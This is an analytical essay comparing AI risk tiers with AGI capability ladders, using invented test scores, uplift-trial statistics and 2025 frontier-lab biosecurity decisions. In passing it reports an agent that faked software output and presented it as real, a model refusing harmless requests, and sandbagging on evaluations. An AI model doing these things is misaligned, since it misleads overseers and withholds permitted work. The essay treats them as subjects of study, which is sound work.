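Anyone who says a model is AGI therefore needs to say by which measure. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither the head of Nvidia nor OpenAI's president named a definition or a test when they said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

### Two invented models

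A simple example shows how a risk tier and a ladder can disagree even when they use exactly the same test results. Suppose that testers score models in ten areas, one of which is hazardous biology, and that each score is a percentile among skilled adults. Suppose also that a developer puts a model in its high biology tier if the model scores 80 or more in hazardous biology. (Real thresholds concern how much a model helps someone, which a single percentile can't capture.)

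Model A scores 90 in hazardous biology. In the other nine areas it scores 95, 85, 80, 45, 40, 35, 30, 10 and 0. Model B scores 60 in all ten areas.

| Way of ranking | Model A | Model B | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten scores | 51 | 60 | B |
| Areas at or above the 50th percentile | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | B |
| Lowest score | 0 | 60 | B |
| Hazardous biology, with the tier at 80 | 90, in the tier | 60, not in the tier | A |

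Model B is the better general system whether a ladder uses the mean, the majority or the minimum of a model's scores. Morris and colleagues would call it Competent, since it beats the median skilled adult in every area, while Model A would stay at Emerging. Yet only Model A needs the extra safeguards, because a risk tier depends on one score. Risk tiers and AGI ladders can therefore put the same models in opposite orders.

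The biology score constrains the mean very little. A model that scores 80 in biology could average anywhere from 8, if it scored 0 in the other nine areas, to 98, if it scored 100 in all of them. A model that scores 79 in biology and 100 in the other nine areas would average 97.9 and still be outside the tier.

If the top level of a ladder with a minimum rule required at least 80 in every area, and hazardous biology were one of the areas, every model at the top level would also be in the high risk tier. A model could still be in the tier without reaching the top level, as Model A shows. A majority rule doesn't guarantee that top-level models are in the tier, because hazardous biology could be one of the areas where a model is weak.

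The rules can also rank the same models differently. Suppose Model A's developer fixes its worst weakness, raising that score from 0 to 95. Its mean rises to 60.5, just above Model B's. But it still reaches the 50th percentile in only five of the ten areas, and its lowest score is now 10, so Model B still ranks higher under the other two rules. Model A's biology score and risk tier don't change.

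### Do real models differ in this way?

One objection is that nobody builds models like these two. Abilities in real models are correlated, so a model that is better than another in one area tends to be better in the rest. If so, a model with Model B's higher general scores would normally have the higher biology score too, and the tier and the ladder would put the same model first.

There is good evidence for the correlation. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions and found that their profiles had broadly the same shape and differed mainly in overall level, with two Gemini 3 models at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many abilities rise with the amount of computing power used in a model's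 initial training. Their own scores fit this pattern, since GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains and lower in none.

The research group Epoch AI summarises general progress in a single index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Such an index would be of little use if a model's results on different tests were unrelated.

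The example exaggerates how often a risk tier and an AGI ladder will rank two models in opposite orders. Model B is the less realistic of the two, because the systems in the workplace study shared a pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and a model with equal scores in everything would have been an exception.

But even when abilities are correlated and models improve at all of them, the models can remain much better at some than at others. Similarly, the pupils with the best history marks in a school may also have the best physics marks, yet still do badly in physics because everyone there finds it harder than history.

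A model can be in a high tier and far from AGI simply because biology is one of its stronger areas. Suppose an earlier version of Model A had every score a fifth lower. It would score 72 in hazardous biology, which is outside the tier, and average about 41. If all its scores then grew in proportion, it would enter the tier at 80 in biology with a mean of only about 45. Real percentiles wouldn't grow this evenly, but the example shows that the gap can appear even when the abilities are perfectly correlated.

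Hazardous biology is probably one of the stronger areas for current models. In the workplace study, the highest estimates were for semantic memory (general knowledge), language and social cognition, and the lowest included planning actions and reasoning about how to reach a goal. GPT-5's profile on the Hendrycks scale is similar, with nearly full marks for knowledge, language and mathematics and no marks for storing new memories. Those strengths are mostly the ones a model needs to advise a novice. None of the workplace study's eight dimensions was hazardous biology, so its place among the stronger areas is inferred from the kind of help involved.

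The exact pattern of weaknesses is less certain. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) lists understanding other people's minds and feelings as difficult for current AI, while the workplace study put social cognition among the strengths. The two may well be referring to different tests. *Cognitive Dark Matter* traces the unevenness to missing abilities such as metacognition and flexible thinking, which people use to make up for their weaknesses. For example, a student who gets a bad mark after putting off work can notice the problem and try harder.

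It also warns that experience with people is a poor guide to how an AI system's performance on one task will carry over to another. This may be why it sounds contradictory to say that a model is dangerous in biology and far from general intelligence. A person who can troubleshoot a virology experiment can almost certainly remember what happened last week, so people naturally assume the same of a model.

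If abilities rise together, a model will usually have reached the high biology tier by the time it gets close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues are more cautious about when more severe systems such as "Pandemic AI" would arrive. They define Pandemic AI as a system that can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and say that strategically important kinds of AI like this could arrive before or after AGI.

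Nobody can yet count how often one model has a higher risk tier than another but a lower score on an AGI ladder. That would require both a tier and a ladder score for many models, and the Hendrycks paper scores only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which rank in the same order on both measures.

Reversals are most likely where developers deliberately change one ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recounts Chollet's argument that enough training data can make a system skilled at a task without giving it any broader ability to reason. A company that trained a modest model heavily on laboratory protocols could produce something like Model A. Another company could remove dangerous biology from a strong general model's training data, and if the gap in its knowledge lasted, the result would be more like Model B.

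## What does "cannot rule out" mean, and how does it differ from showing an ability?

Models A and B had exact scores, but real tests of a dangerous ability often end without a clear answer. Testers may find that a model is below a capability threshold, that it is above it, or that the evidence doesn't settle the question. In the third case, the "cannot rule out" standard gives a different result from the demonstrated-ability standard, which AGI ladders use.

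| What the tests establish | "Cannot rule out" standard | Demonstrated-ability standard |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold | No extra safeguards | No promotion |
| Undetermined | Extra safeguards | No promotion |
| The model is above the threshold | Extra safeguards | Promotion |

"Cannot rule out" means that a model might meet a threshold, even if it probably doesn't. A developer who sees a one-in-ten chance that the model meets it, for example, hasn't ruled it out. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, on the first use of ASL-3. Kaplan said the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

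### How three companies handle an undetermined result

Anthropic wrote the most explicit rule. Under its 2025 policy, since replaced, if the company couldn't show that a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic warned that for some time it might have models that weren't demonstrably close to a threshold but that it still couldn't show were far enough below it.

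The policy was less clear about how far below a threshold a model had to be to keep the lower protections. Another footnote apparently let models "just barely below the threshold" keep them while the company limited further training. Anthropic also had to show that any model it placed under ASL-3 didn't need the stricter ASL-4, so doubt about one threshold didn't automatically mean treating a model as past the next.

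The main text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains no such rule. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to suggest that a model may have reached a tier. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores and other evidence, then decides that the model has reached the tier, that it hasn't, or that the company needs deeper research, such as a laboratory study. In practice, when the result was undetermined, OpenAI has repeatedly applied the safeguards anyway and called the decision precautionary. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on biological and nuclear threats, recommends that other developers do the same.

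OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains one of these decisions, about whether a coding model belonged in the High tier for cybersecurity. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced security flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose a test for each skill. A model has to do well on all three to be High, but doing well isn't enough, partly because the simulated networks in the tests have no defenders who might notice the attack.

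Tests like these can show that a model is below the threshold but not that it is above it. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, wasn't consistent enough, so OpenAI could judge it to be below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three tests, so OpenAI had no test result that counted against a High rating and treated the model as High. OpenAI later applied the same standard to its top tier when it rated Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

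Google adds caution earlier, by setting alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. An alert threshold is meant to warn that a model may reach the critical level before Google next carries out a full assessment, so the margin has to allow for future progress as well as for errors in the tests. Suppose that a score of 80 on some test corresponds to the critical level, that the test can be wrong by 5 points, and that models typically gain another 5 points between assessments. A sensible alert threshold would be 70. (These numbers are invented, and Google may also use expert judgement to decide whether a model has reached an alert threshold.)

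When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but it also lets Google change a threshold after its own model has reached it.

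An alert is a weaker finding than "cannot rule out". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses the label "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level) when the evidence leaves open whether a model has reached that level, after allowing a safety margin for the limits of the tests. Models with this label also get the corresponding safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity but didn't get the label. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and kept safeguards in place as a precaution.

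### Opposite starting assumptions

Statisticians begin a test with a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and reject it only when the data would be surprising if it were true. A researcher placing a model on an AGI ladder in effect starts by assuming that the model lacks the ability, while a developer trying to rule out a danger starts by assuming that the model has it. Weak evidence is not enough to reject either assumption.

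Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it at least doubles novices' success rate at a laboratory task. The developer recruits 80 novices and gives half of them the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. In the group with the model, 12 of 40 succeed (30%), compared with 8 of 40 in the other group (20%), so the ratio of the success rates is 1.5.

With so few people, luck could easily have produced that ratio. A common way to allow for luck is to calculate a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. If *a* of *m* people succeed with the model and *b* of *n* succeed without it, the ends of the interval are

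ratio × exp(±1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/*m* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*)).

For this trial, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.3. It includes both 1, which would mean the model doesn't help at all, and 2, which would mean it is dangerous, so the trial can't rule out either possibility.

Now suppose the developer runs the trial with ten times as many people and gets the same success rates. The interval shrinks to between about 1.2 and 1.9. The whole interval is now above 1 and below the danger threshold of 2, so the model clearly helps, but not enough to reach the threshold.

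| Invented trial | Ratio | 95% interval | Does the model help? | Does it at least double success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 against 8 of 40 | 1.5 | 0.7 to 3.3 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| 120 of 400 against 80 of 400 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.9 | Yes | No |
| 220 of 400 against 80 of 400 | 2.75 | 2.2 to 3.4 | Yes | Yes |

A developer using the "cannot rule out" standard would apply safeguards after the small trial but wouldn't need to after the 120-against-80 trial. If a ladder had a level for models that help novices at all, a researcher would withhold that level after the small trial and award it after the larger one. Better evidence about the same model would therefore lower its risk tier and raise its rating.

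The questions also need different amounts of evidence. If success rates stayed at 30% and 20%, about 150 people in each group would be enough to show that the model helps, but ruling out a doubling would take about 300. With 200 in each group, the developer would know that the model helped but not whether it was dangerous.

The small trial isn't reassuring, because a researcher could truthfully report "no significant difference" between the groups even though the true ratio might be 3. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) say that researchers who get such a result should run an equivalence test before they say anything about safety. This test checks whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. They also want trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a real danger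 is worse than raising a false alarm.

The conclusion depends on how large that smallest effect is. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example. With that threshold, even the 80-person trial would be reassuring, because its interval ends at 3.3. A developer could therefore avoid a "cannot rule out" conclusion by raising the threshold instead of collecting more data, which is a good reason to set the threshold before the trial begins.

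### Risk tests that require proof of danger

Some risk tests reverse the burden of proof. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights used on an unreleased model. Non-experts wrote attack plans, some with the model and some with only internet search, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model.

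The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the difference on some measure was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the measure's full range. Both conditions had to hold for plans that people wrote from scratch with the model and for plans that people had already written and then revised with it. The researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm among all the comparisons. With 20 comparisons, for example, the significance threshold for each would be 0.25% instead of 5%.

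Under these rules, the researchers found material uplift from the model only for radiological weapons. That does not rule out material uplift for the other three kinds. Chemical plans that people revised with the model, for instance, improved on some operational measures without meeting the full criterion. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict statistical corrections like Bonferroni can hide real risks.

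The method was stricter in practice than its definition suggests. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon added safeguards when results came near the threshold, as well as when they met it, and then tested the model again. A company that requires proof of danger can recover some of the caution of the "cannot rule out" standard this way, if it decides in advance how close a result must be to trigger safeguards.

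*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies and recommends describing in detail how people use the model and where they get stuck. It draws on a pilot study in which volunteers mostly managed the laboratory task without AI. The calculation above would not work for a task that easy. If 60% of people succeed with only the internet, no model can double their success rate, so a large enough trial will "rule out" the threshold however capable the model is.

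Description would reveal that problem, and it could also show whether novices failed because of bad advice or poor manual skill. But a developer deciding whether to apply safeguards also needs some idea of how large an effect the study could have missed, so the two methods work best together.

Absence is also hard to show in automated tests, especially when the harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a model that gives a harmful response to 1 prompt in 1,000 with one that does so for 1 in 2,000. Suppose that testers try 520 prompts and see no harmful responses. The result is only slightly less likely if the model is the riskier one:

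(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77.

A tester who first thought the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the higher one at about 44%, only slightly below the original 50%. Lowering it to about 5% would take roughly 6,000 prompts without a harmful response, or roughly 60,000 if both rates were ten times lower.

### How much doubt is too much?

A 95% interval is a scientific convention that was not chosen for decisions about pandemic risk. A developer could instead compare the cost of safeguards with the harm they are likely to prevent. Let *p* be the probability that a model meets the threshold, and *L* the expected harm from releasing it without safeguards if it does. Let *C* be the cost of the safeguards, and *r* the share of the harm they prevent.

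Without safeguards, the expected loss is *pL*. With them, it is *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The safeguards are worth having when they prevent more expected harm than they cost, which happens when

*p* > *C*/(*rL*).

As an illustration, suppose that *C* is 20, *L* is 5,000 and *r* is 0.5, with costs and harms in millions of dollars. The cut-off is 20 / (0.5 × 5,000), or 0.8%. The developer should apply safeguards even if it is 99% sure that the model is below the threshold, because the remaining 1% chance is above the cut-off.

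*L* is much smaller than the damage from a successful attack because it accounts for how unlikely an attack is. If there is a 1% chance that the model leads to an attack costing $500 billion, *L* is $5 billion, as in the example. Google DeepMind tries to estimate harm for its CBRN scenarios but calls the estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data. If *L* could be ten times higher or lower, the cut-off could be anywhere from 0.08% to 8%.

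The formula can also justify less caution. If the safeguards prevented only 5% of the harm, the cut-off would rise to 8%, and if they also cost ten times as much, it would rise to 80%. A developer with safeguards that poor would probably do better to withhold the model, an option the formula leaves out.

The cost rule can be stricter than the usual statistical one. After the 80-person trial, a developer that began with no opinion about the ratio would put the chance of at least a doubling at about 23%, far above the 0.8% cut-off. After the 800-person trial with a ratio of 1.5, the chance would be about 1.1%. The 95% interval then excludes the threshold, but the chance is still above the cut-off, so on these figures the developer should keep the safeguards. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the chance would fall to about 0.5%, and the developer could drop the safeguards.

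The same reasoning gives a much higher cut-off for an AGI ladder. If wrongly promoting a model is as bad as wrongly holding it back, a researcher should promote it when it is more than 50% likely to have the ability. If a wrong promotion is 19 times as bad, the cut-off is 95%. A model with a 10% chance of having some ability would therefore get safeguards if the ability was dangerous, but no credit for it on the ladder.

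### Why tests understate what a model can do

A test measures only what testers managed to get out of a model, through a process researchers call elicitation. Results can improve with better prompts, extra training, more computing time for each answer, or software that lets the model use tools. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people might later get from the model.

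Safety training can also hide an ability, because a model that refuses a question looks like one that doesn't know the answer. On one set of biology questions about troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which OpenAI says explains an apparent dip in its score. OpenAI therefore counts such responses as successes when it places a model in a tier, as it did with Astra.

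Suppose a model answers 50 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30. Its ordinary score is 50%, and its score on the questions it tried is 71%. OpenAI's method counts the refusals as correct, which gives 80%. That is probably too high, since the model would surely have got some of the 30 wrong, but it prevents refusals from making the model look safer than it is.

Weak elicitation affects the two standards differently. A model that succeeds at a task despite clumsy prompts has shown the ability, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested poorly. If testers don't notice the weak elicitation, the model's rating on an AGI scale will be too low, which someone can correct later. In a risk assessment, the same mistake can lead a developer to clear a dangerous model.

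A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability therefore has to show that its testers tried about as hard as a real attacker would. Anthropic's 2025 policy required tests on versions of the model without safety training, because attackers might get round the safeguards or steal the weights. The testers also had to allow for improvements that a moderately resourced group could make, including expert prompting and extra training. Google warns in its framework that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out an ability than the company does into assessing it.

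A model might also deliberately do worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model is able to do this and tends to, OpenAI's framework calls for a testing method that overcomes it, or else a cautious upper estimate of the model's true performance.

The statistical interval allows for chance in which novices ended up in which group, but not for poor prompts or a badly chosen task. Suppose the developer in the invented trial thinks that better elicitation could raise the ratio by as much as a quarter. To rule out a doubling, it now needs an interval that ends below 1.6, because 1.6 × 1.25 = 2. The interval from the 800-person trial ended at 1.9, so that trial no longer rules out a doubling.

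### Can a developer ever rule anything out?

One objection is that nobody can prove a model will never help anyone make a weapon. If so, every model will eventually be placed in a high tier, and its tier will reflect the limits of testing more than the model's abilities.

Anthropic's version of the standard didn't require certainty, so the objection doesn't apply to it. The company had to show only that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available ways of improving models after their initial training. Its 2025 policy listed the evidence that would be enough. Anthropic had to identify the most likely and most serious ways people could misuse the model, and show in well-designed tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful help from the model, and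 to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests.

The hardest part was probably the list of possible misuses, because Anthropic had to argue convincingly that it hadn't left out any substantial threat, which is close to proving a negative. Still, other people can check such an argument, and outside experts can point out missing threats.

Developers have also cleared some models in practice, which shows that a model can pass the standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the CBRN threshold, and that Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach it. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its critical level for CBRN, but concluded after more analysis that it hadn't.

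A model far below the threshold is much easier to clear. In the invented trial with the stricter limit of 1.6, about 210 people in each group would be enough to clear a model that raised success only from 20% to 22%. If the model raised success from 20% to 30%, the developer would need about 5,800 people in each group, and 11,600 novices are too many to train in a laboratory. Anthropic likewise reports that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold.

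Cheap tests also work best on weak models. Google DeepMind uses multiple-choice questions about knowledge that an attacker would need but that wouldn't be enough to cause harm. A model that does badly on them is less likely to be dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be. As models improve and pass these tests, developers lose the easiest way to rule out dangerous abilities and must rely on slower, more expensive evidence. The objection is therefore partly right about models near a threshold, whose status may stay unclear until they clearly cross it or the developer replaces them.

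The objection is strongest when a company doesn't say what evidence would be enough. Google's tracked capability level for models that might evade human control applies when, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the policy, calls this definition "notably vague" because it is unclear which tests would decide whether a model meets it. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about the same results.

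Similarly, the main text of OpenAI's framework doesn't specify what evidence would reverse a precautionary High rating. In the invented trial, a developer could fill this gap by publishing a commitment, before recruiting anyone, to remove the safeguards if the interval ends below 1.6 and outside experts agree that the testers tried hard enough. Gupta and colleagues recommend fixing the criteria before collecting data so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result.

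## On what evidence were the first models placed in a high biological tier?

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind placed models in a high biological tier based mostly on written tests and the opinions of experts who had tried the models. This evidence showed that the models gave useful advice on some parts of making a biological weapon, but none of the companies had shown that the advice was enough for a novice to make one.

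### Claude Opus 4: a score below the mark

Anthropic made the first of these decisions in May 2025. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 divides the company's tests into "rule-out" tests, which can show only that a model is below a threshold, and "rule-in" tests, which are meant to show that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually involve trials with people, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

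Anthropic ran one trial with people. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants did not have to carry out any part of them.

The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Dividing by the internet group's score gives an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

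That was reasonable with so few participants. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been above 2.8. Anthropic gives margins of 13 percentage points either way for both groups. If those are 95% intervals, the data fit any uplift from about 1.4 to 4.4, so Opus 4 clearly helped, but the trial couldn't show on which side of 2.8 it belonged. (On the same reading, Sonnet 4's range runs from about 0.9 to 3.0, so the trial alone didn't quite clear that model either.)

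The trial also could not have shown that Opus 4 added significant risk. In practice, it could only clear the model or leave the question open. Since the internet group scored 25%, even perfect plans from the Opus 4 group would have meant an uplift of 4, short of the 5 that Anthropic associated with significant added risk. Anthropic also offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was out of reach too, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

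Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| First long virology task | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
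| Virology troubleshooting questions | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |
| Getting past DNA suppliers' security checks | One complete success | None | None |

Opus 4 scored below the threshold on the weapons questions, the laboratory questions, the DNA suppliers' checks and the planning trial. It passed a rule-in threshold only once, on the first virology task, which allowed five attempts. The troubleshooting questions can't have decided the tier, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts on them and Anthropic had cleared that model. Anthropic also considered the weapons questions unreliable because human graders scored them.

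Expert opinion seems to have mattered more. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process. Several outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. But Deloitte also found that it made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Every participant in the planning trial also made critical errors.

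Anthropic had partly decided to activate ASL-3 before it had any of these results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it resolved to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections working before it needed them, and it wanted to start improving them early. The activation is therefore weaker evidence of what Opus 4 could do than it would have been if Anthropic had waited for the test results before deciding.

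The evidence was also almost entirely biological, although the threshold covered all CBRN weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical, nuclear or radiological tests of its own. It relied on British and American government institutes for chemical risks, and on a US nuclear agency whose results it doesn't publish. The first ASL-3 classifiers targeted only biological weapons.

Anthropic had shown that people wrote better plans with Opus 4 than with the internet alone, but it had not ruled out that the model could significantly help them carry out such a plan.

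Meanwhile, Opus 4 was still unreliable at software and research work. It solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 software problems that would take a person more than an hour. The compiler it wrote for an unfamiliar programming language passed 64% of the basic tests and 9% of the advanced ones. It was much worse than people at reading figures from scientific papers. None of the four Anthropic researchers who tried it on their own work thought it could fully replace a junior researcher.

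### The models Anthropic cleared, and the tier it ruled out

Anthropic's treatment of its other models shows how much the decisions depended on judgement. After Deloitte regraded the planning trial with an updated marking scheme, Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53. Anthropic judged the model to be far enough below the threshold, but noted that it had improved on some of the biological tests.

The evidence for clearing Sonnet 4 was mixed. It matched Opus 4 on the weapons questions and scored in the middle range on both virology tasks, which calls for further evaluation under Anthropic's rules. The trial participants had used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. But Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Anthropic planned more tests but didn't expect them to change its decision.

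To rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4, Anthropic tested whether models could design new things rather than follow known methods, because the ASL-4 threshold concerned help for state weapons programmes. The models clearly fell below the lower mark on four of six computational biology tasks. Some outputs passed it on the other two, though Anthropic also found that models could score well on some of the tasks by looking up published answers.

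Anthropic also used a set of questions on creative but harmless biological engineering. Opus 4 scored 45% and Sonnet 3.7 scored 41%, a difference well within the margins of error. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which wrote the questions, expected human experts to score about 10%, so it's hard to say what a safe score would be. Anthropic didn't treat the result as strong evidence against ASL-4.

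Finally, a single bioengineering and biosecurity expert spent two days testing whether Opus 4 could help someone with similar expertise design a new threat. The expert found it somewhat helpful in at least one place but no better overall than Sonnet 3.7. One person's opinion is weak evidence for ruling out so serious a danger. But all three kinds of evidence suggested that Opus 4 was barely more capable than a model Anthropic considered far from the higher threshold, and their agreement makes the conclusion more believable than any one of them would alone.

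### ChatGPT agent: small steps towards High

OpenAI first rated a model High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) concedes that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of seemingly minor improvements could move a model over the threshold.

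A company that compares each model only with the one before might never notice an important change, and the argument helps prevent that mistake. But the argument gives no way to tell which small step crosses the threshold, so it can justify a High rating for almost any model that comes after a borderline one. Evidence that this particular step crossed the threshold has to come from the tests.

On OpenAI's own question sets, the step was small:

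- On virology troubleshooting, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the human average.
- On finding errors in published laboratory protocols, it had the best score of any model OpenAI tested but was still below the median PhD scientist, at 42%.
- On questions about tacit knowledge, every model beat 63%, a score that only a fifth of the PhD experts exceeded. None reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.

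SecureBio found the agent about as good as o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model, except on tasks that required finding and combining several sources, where the agent was better. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. However, SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biases the comparison in the agent's favour. The product also changed during part of the testing. The agent then began to answer after a few seconds of thought instead of a long search, and its scores fell below o3's.

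OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that didn't refuse. They rated its performance about 7.7 out of 10 on average and considered its knowledge comparable to a specialist's. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and could judge its answers. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, but the experts thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement. Some of the agent's mistakes could have led even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

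The experts worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying. OpenAI had evidence that the agent could give specialist-level answers and save trained people a lot of reading. It had not ruled out that a persistent novice could use those answers to succeed.

The agent did worse on practical tasks than on tests of knowledge. In one of SecureBio's tests, it couldn't install or run some biology software, so it wrote a substitute and presented the output as if it had come from the real program. It also failed to break into either of two simulated computer networks without help, including one that OpenAI had designed to be easy.

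### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: an alert based on expert estimates

On August 1, two weeks after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had enough knowledge about some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold, an early warning set below the critical capability level. Google DeepMind needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level, so it released the model with extra safeguards.

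The alert was based mainly on a survey of eight experts from inside the company and seven from outside. They worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with its help and how much time the attacker would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI, but they estimated that the model helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process.

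No novices took part, so these were experts' guesses about what other people could do. The guesses could be too high, because an expert who uses a model can discard its bad answers almost without noticing. Google DeepMind's external testers found that the model was good at simplifying complex questions and that its answers were sometimes specific enough to act on, but that it was occasionally inconsistent or wrong in ways only an expert would catch.

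The written tests were less decisive. Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every set of multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, its answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but they didn't consistently help a user through all the hardest steps.

Google DeepMind had therefore shown that Deep Think increased technical knowledge, and had expert estimates of uplift at some stages. It had not ruled out that the model met the full definition of the critical level, which then required a substantial increase in a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The company later concluded that the model was below that level, which makes Deep Think a useful check on how to interpret the other decisions of 2025.

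Deep Think was better than its predecessor at mathematics but worse at following instructions, partly because it sometimes refused harmless requests. It trailed human experts overall on a set of machine-learning research problems that Google DeepMind described as simpler than real ones. It solved 3 of 11 tests of whether it could work out and use facts about its own situation.

### GPT-5: a new tier without a new ability

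GPT-5 followed within a week, and its High rating was the one least based on new test results. OpenAI described the model as still on the cusp of the threshold and said it applied the rating mainly to prepare for future updates that might be more capable.

In SecureBio's results, GPT-5's reasoning version was no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had left below High a few months earlier. OpenAI therefore needed a reason other than these results to place the new model in High.

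| SecureBio's questions | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Working with human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Very hard biology questions | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

GPT-5 and o3 also performed at about the same level on SecureBio's longer tasks and manual tests. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 did worse than o3 on tacit knowledge and one percentage point better on a new set of questions about failed experiments. Every model OpenAI tested, including GPT-5, scored below the median PhD scientist at correcting published protocols.

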